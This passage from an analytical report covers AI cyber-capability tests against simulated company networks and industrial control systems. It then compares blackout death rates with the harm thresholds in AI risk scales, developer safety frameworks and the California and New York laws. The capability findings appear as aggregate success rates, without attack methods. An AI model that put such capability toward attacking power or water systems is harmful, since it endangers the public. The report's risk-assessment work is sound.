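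Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute soon weakened that conclusion. The institute measures whether AI can complete a whole attack on a simulated network. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attacks on both networks in the latest tests, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. It completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company in 6 of 10 attempts and a seven-step attack on a simulated industrial control system in 3 of 10. No earlier model had completed the industrial attack.

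With only 10 attempts, the true success rate on the industrial system could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Success in a simulation also doesn't show that a model could defeat the staff and safety equipment of a working power company.

*AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) describes a larger test that the security company Frenos published in October. Frenos gave 10 models information about possible industrial targets and asked them to plan attacks with specific goals. Three models produced a successful plan in about 90% of attempts. Three others that Frenos considered frontier models succeeded in only 18% to 32%. Among models that anyone can download, the best foreign one succeeded 36% of the time and the best American one 5%.

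The test included 2,520 attempts at complete plans, or about 250 per model if Frenos divided them equally, so chance cannot explain such large differences. Some models may have refused more often, but Frenos did not name the models, so this is hard to check. The models planned attacks but did not carry them out. However, Frenos used a fairly simple setup, and its co-founder Harry Thomas told Sabin that better tools could have improved the results.

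AI also saves skilled people time. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government research centre, used Claude to reproduce attacks on a model water treatment plant so that defenders could study them. Anthropic says the laboratory estimated that this took three hours instead of several weeks. Both attackers and defenders benefit from that speed, but a power company may need months to fix a weakness that an attacker can find in a few hours.

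This evidence is more directly relevant to SaferAI's scenarios than to GovAI's. An AI that can complete an attack on one simulated industrial system, even unreliably, could plausibly help a state unit disrupt one electricity company. The blackout in GovAI's scenario requires successful attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets. Suppose an attacker needed 50 successes and each attempt worked 30% of the time. The attacker would have to try about 170 targets, and each of the 120 or so failures could alert defenders.

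Still, AI could weaken the constraint that Van der Merwe identified. Operational capacity has been limited because skilled people are scarce, but an attacker could run many copies of a capable model at once. None of these tests measured whether such a group of AI agents could coordinate attacks on many targets, or keep the power off while engineers tried to restore it. Those abilities would determine whether AI made a week-long blackout more likely, so testing them would be more informative than testing another plan against a single plant.

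## Death counts in AI severity scales, company frameworks and laws

Researchers, companies and legislators have set numerical thresholds for severe or catastrophic harm from AI. Either a set number of deaths or a set financial loss is enough to meet most of these thresholds. Death rates from past blackouts show how large an outage would have to be to cause each number of deaths, and whether it would reach the financial threshold first.

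### The five-level scale in the 2026 expert study

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged how much harm each of 24 AI risks might do by September 2030. They used a scale with five levels of severity and ten kinds of harm, three of which matter most for blackouts.

| Level | Physical harm | Example of a power cut | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, negligible | None to minor injuries | Localised outage | Under $10,000 |
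| 2, minor | Injuries but no deaths | City-wide outage | $10,000–$1 million |
| 3, substantial | 1–99 casualties | Multiple towns lose services | $1 million–$100 million |
| 4, severe | Up to 1 million deaths | Multiple cities without power | $100 million–$10 billion |
| 5, catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | Multiple countries without power | $100 billion–$10 trillion or more |

Real blackouts can match more than one level. The 2003 blackout in New York was level 2 as a city-wide outage, level 3 by its death toll of about 90, and level 4 by its damage in the city, which was about $1.1 billion at GovAI's implied cost of $143 per person-day. The ten-hour blackout in Spain and Portugal left two countries without power, which matches the example for level 5. Its excess deaths, about 173, put it at level 4, and the eight deaths reported at the time would put it at level 3.

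At the working range of death rates, a million deaths would take

1,000,000 deaths ÷ 5 to 20 deaths per million person-days = 50 to 200 billion person-days.

The 55 million people affected in Spain and Portugal would have to go without power for two and a half to ten years. If all 450 million people in the European Union lost power, the blackout would have to last roughly four to fifteen months.

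Level 5 could fairly be read as meaning something far longer than the blackout of April 2025, since its full description is "continental to global infrastructure collapse" and a collapse presumably lasts. If food and water supplies failed for months, the measured rates would no longer apply, and a million people could die much sooner than the calculation suggests. But on that reading the length of the blackout matters more than the number of countries, and the scale doesn't give a length, so an expert who remembered the Iberian blackout could easily have pictured one lasting ten hours.

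The reply also doesn't help with level 2. Ten hours without power in a city of 100,000 would probably kill nobody, so the description fits a small city, but it doesn't fit even a one-day outage in a city the size of New York.

The researchers acknowledge that the examples at one level may not be equally severe. They suggest that authoritarian "lock-in", another example at level 5, might be as bad as 100 million deaths rather than one million. The power-cut example, by contrast, can describe an event far milder than its level implies.

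### How the examples could change experts' probabilities

Each expert spread 100 percentage points across the five levels for every risk they knew about. The experts gave level 5 an average probability of 21.0% (95% interval 15.1–27.5%) for weapons and cyberattacks, a category in which 84 of them reported expertise. The average fell to 12% in a scenario where governments and companies take cost-effective precautions. The category also includes biological and autonomous weapons, so attacks on the grid account for only part of either figure.

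An average like this can hide different interpretations of the question. Suppose half the experts thought of a million deaths and gave level 5 a 2% probability, while the other half thought of $100 billion in losses and gave it 40%. The average would be 21%, even though the only experts who considered a million deaths thought them very unlikely.

Some experts probably thought mainly of money, including the one who put the catastrophic level at $20 billion a year. That figure isn't in the scale, but over five years it adds up to the scale's $100 billion. On that reading, thousands of separate thefts and shutdowns would count as a catastrophe even if they killed nobody. Another expert, writing about fraud, imagined criminals manipulating someone with access to a hospital, power grid or water system. That expert expected serious physical harm and gave level 4 a probability of 5%.

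The mismatch could also push the average down. An expert who required a million deaths for level 5 would exclude GovAI's week-long blackout, even though it does $100 billion of damage. The effect on the average is therefore unknown, but it could change the study's conclusions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* highlights five risks that stay above 10% despite precautions. Weapons and cyberattacks, at 12%, would drop off that list if the average were just over two percentage points lower. The researchers warn that small changes to the scale could move a risk across the 10% line.

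They also report that their results agree with forecasting platforms to within a factor of ten, and cite a question on whether AI will cause 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses. Level 5 requires a million deaths, a thousand times as many as that question, so the agreement only weakly supports their probability for level 5. In forecasting tournaments with a threshold of 800 million deaths, the estimated probabilities for 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%.

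Level 5 in the scale's financial column originally began at $10 billion. The researchers raised the threshold to $100 billion after pilot testers pointed out that existing damage already exceeded the lower figure. As a result, a loss of $50 billion now belongs to no level. A similar comparison with past blackouts would improve the infrastructure column, and adding a duration to each example would remove most of the ambiguity.

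### A scale built from Fibonacci numbers

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) applies to AI a method that engineers use for nuclear power stations and spacecraft. Assessors trace how an AI system could cause harm, then choose one band for the harm's likelihood and another for its severity. Each of the six severity levels has a minimum number of deaths and a minimum amount of damage. The last column of the table gives the outage needed to reach each minimum number of deaths, assuming 5 to 20 deaths per million person-days without power.

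| Level | Deaths | Damage | Person-days without power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $10 million | 50,000–200,000 |
| 2 | 20 | $200 million | 1–4 million |
| 3 | 700 | $7 billion | 35–140 million |
| 4 | 40,000 | $40 billion | 2–8 billion |
| 5 | 3.5 million | $35 trillion | 175–700 billion |
| 6 | 500 million | $400 trillion | 25–100 trillion |

The death figures come from multiplying successive Fibonacci numbers (a sequence in which each number is the sum of the previous two) and rounding the results:

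21; 21 × 34 = 714; 714 × 55 = 39,270; 39,270 × 89 ≈ 3.5 million; 3.5 million × 144 ≈ 503 million.

Wisakanto and colleagues chose this pattern because harm from AI could spread through society in widening steps. They did not fit it to data on disasters, but the lower levels suit blackouts fairly well. The New York and Iberia blackouts fall in level 2, where the paper's examples include a plane crash. Puerto Rico's blackout after Hurricane Maria falls in level 3, alongside Hurricane Katrina and the attacks of 11 September 2001. The outages at the top two levels are so far beyond anything measured that the calculation has little meaning.

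How deaths are counted can change a disaster's level. Texas had an estimated 702 excess deaths in the week of the 2021 storm, just enough for level 3, but its official count of 246 would put it in level 2. An assessor who used death certificates for one disaster and excess deaths for another could easily rank them in the wrong order.

At four of the six levels, the damage is $10 million per death. Level 4 has only $1 million per death, perhaps because its $40 billion should be $400 billion. The table has at least one other apparent error, since level 5 requires fewer job losses (15,000) than level 4 (12 million). GovAI's blackout, with 3,500 to 14,000 deaths and $100 billion of damage, is level 3 by deaths but level 4 by damage. If the level 4 figure should be $400 billion, the blackout is level 3 by both.

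### Thresholds set by companies and governments

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on the most serious risks from its models, counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI deliberately set this bar high and says its safeguards also cover many lesser harms. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how it meets new legal requirements, and confirmed that the *Preparedness Framework* was still the foundation of its approach.

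*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of twelve AI developers. All twelve scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without any measurable condition. Google DeepMind has deliberately left its threshold for severe harm open, saying that society should decide. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) therefore set its own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties in a single incident.

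The reviewers based this partly on a risk scale from the National Protective Security Authority, a UK government body that advises on security. On that scale, a severe incident kills 101 to 1,000 people, causes thousands of casualties or costs billions of pounds.

Two American state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, set lower thresholds. Both require large AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk. New York's legislature first set the threshold at 100 people dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion of damage, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An amendment signed in March 2026 brought key definitions into line with California's (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It now defines a catastrophic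 risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, in a single incident (Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

The incident must also involve one of a few listed acts by the model. Under California's law, a cyberattack qualifies if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. A blackout that killed 500 people might therefore fall outside the definition if human hackers directed every step and used AI only to write code.

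### Would the deaths or the dollars come first?

At $143 of damage per person-day and 5 to 20 deaths per million person-days, a blackout does between $7 million and $29 million of damage for every death. It would reach a threshold's damage figure first if the threshold sets less damage per death than this, and the death figure first if it sets more. Level 5 of the expert study sets only $100,000 per death, so a blackout would reach the damage figure long before the death figure. If "thousands" in OpenAI's definition means at least 2,000 people and "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, the definition sets $100 million per death, and a blackout would reach the death figure first.

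The table gives the outage needed to reach each half, using those minimums for OpenAI and £2 billion for the UK's "billions".

| Threshold | Person-days to reach the deaths | Person-days to reach the money | Reached first |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, level 5 | 50–200 billion | 700 million | Money |
| Wisakanto and colleagues, level 3 | 35–140 million | 49 million | Either |
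| OpenAI, severe harm | 100–400 million | 1.4 billion | Deaths |
| UK security authority, severe | 5–20 million | About 19 million | Usually deaths |
| California and New York, catastrophic risk | 2.5–10 million | 7 million, if all losses count | Either |

GovAI's blackout, at 700 million person-days, therefore counts as catastrophic in the expert study only because of its cost, and meets OpenAI's definition of severe harm only because of its deaths. To cause 2,000 deaths, a blackout would need to affect about 14 to 57 million people for a week. The thresholds in the American laws are far lower. A one-day outage affecting 2.5 to 10 million people would be expected to kill more than 50 of them, and New York City's blackout was that size.

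At a higher cost per person-day, a blackout would reach the money thresholds after fewer person-days. At the $650 implied by the Lloyd's scenario, it would reach $1 billion after only 1.5 million person-days, before it caused 50 deaths. It would reach OpenAI's $200 billion threshold after about 300 million person-days, which is within the range for 2,000 deaths.

The state laws, however, count only property damage or loss, and much of a blackout's cost is lost work and trade. A cyberattack might also leave most buildings and equipment intact. If a tenth of the $143 cost per person-day were property damage, that damage would reach $1 billion after 70 million person-days, with 350 to 1,400 expected deaths by then. A blackout caused by hacking is therefore likely to meet these laws' thresholds for deaths and injuries before it meets the one for property damage.

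Serious injuries could matter most, because doctors can identify the patients. During the 2003 blackout, one New York hospital admitted 37 people whose breathing equipment had stopped working. If a court counted such admissions as serious injuries, a city-wide blackout could pass the threshold of 50 within hours, and nobody would need to estimate excess deaths.

### Can deaths without names count in law?

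An excess-death count does not identify who died. This is not a problem for most of what the state laws require, because the definition concerns a foreseeable risk, and a developer can only estimate how many people a future attack would kill. An estimate from past blackouts therefore seems as suitable as any other evidence.

After a blackout, a regulator or court may find it hard to decide whether it killed more than 50 people. For the blackouts in New York and Iberia, the answer depends on how deaths are counted. Authorities and reporters linked six deaths to the New York blackout and eight to the Iberian one, but the estimates of excess deaths are 90 and 173. If we take the intervals around those estimates at face value, there is roughly a 95% chance in each case that the true figure is above 50.

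If the law counted only individually attributed deaths, a blackout like these would cause 15 to 22 excess deaths for each death counted. For the legal total to pass 50, there would have to be roughly 750 to 1,100 excess deaths. In Texas the ratio was only about three to one, probably because doctors can recognise hypothermia more easily than a heart attack caused by a power cut.

American civil courts usually ask whether the defendant's conduct more likely than not caused a particular death. Statistics alone rarely meet that test. Over the two days of the New York blackout, about 410 people died where 320 would normally have done so. If we knew nothing else about one of the 410, the chance that the blackout was responsible would be

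90 ÷ 410 ≈ 22%.

The chance that an event caused a particular death passes 50% only when the event more than doubles the usual number of deaths. Accidental deaths in New York more than doubled, from about 10 to 22, so each of the 22 had about a 55% chance of being due to the blackout. To show that a death from illness was probably due to the blackout, a family would need further evidence, such as proof that an oxygen machine had stopped.

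But the laws set a threshold for total deaths, and a total can be nearly certain even when the cause of each death is doubtful. With 410 deaths and a 22% chance for each, we would expect about 90 to be due to the blackout. There is a good argument that this meets a requirement of more than 50 deaths, because the wording does not require identifying which people the blackout killed. A defendant could argue that "the death of" more than 50 people means more than 50 identifiable deaths. No court has yet ruled on New York's amended definition.

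A defendant could also dispute the estimate of excess deaths. Over three days in Spain, chance alone can move the number of deaths by about 115 in either direction, so an attack that killed 60 people across the country would pass the legal threshold of 50 but be indistinguishable from normal variation. Excess deaths can show whether a blackout passed the threshold if it hit a single city, or if it was much deadlier across a country, but not in every case near 50.

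Even with a precise estimate of how many people the blackout killed, a regulator would need evidence that an AI model materially contributed to the blackout. That evidence would have to come from computer logs and the attackers' tools, and it may be harder to obtain than the death toll, especially if the attackers ran a downloaded model on their own machines.

Legislators could settle the first problem by stating that estimated indirect deaths count and naming the body that makes the estimate. Puerto Rico's government accepted a statistical estimate of 2,975 deaths from Hurricane Maria, while families still needed a finding about each death to claim aid. A law on AI could likewise use estimates to determine whether an incident passes the threshold and evidence about each death to determine who receives compensation.
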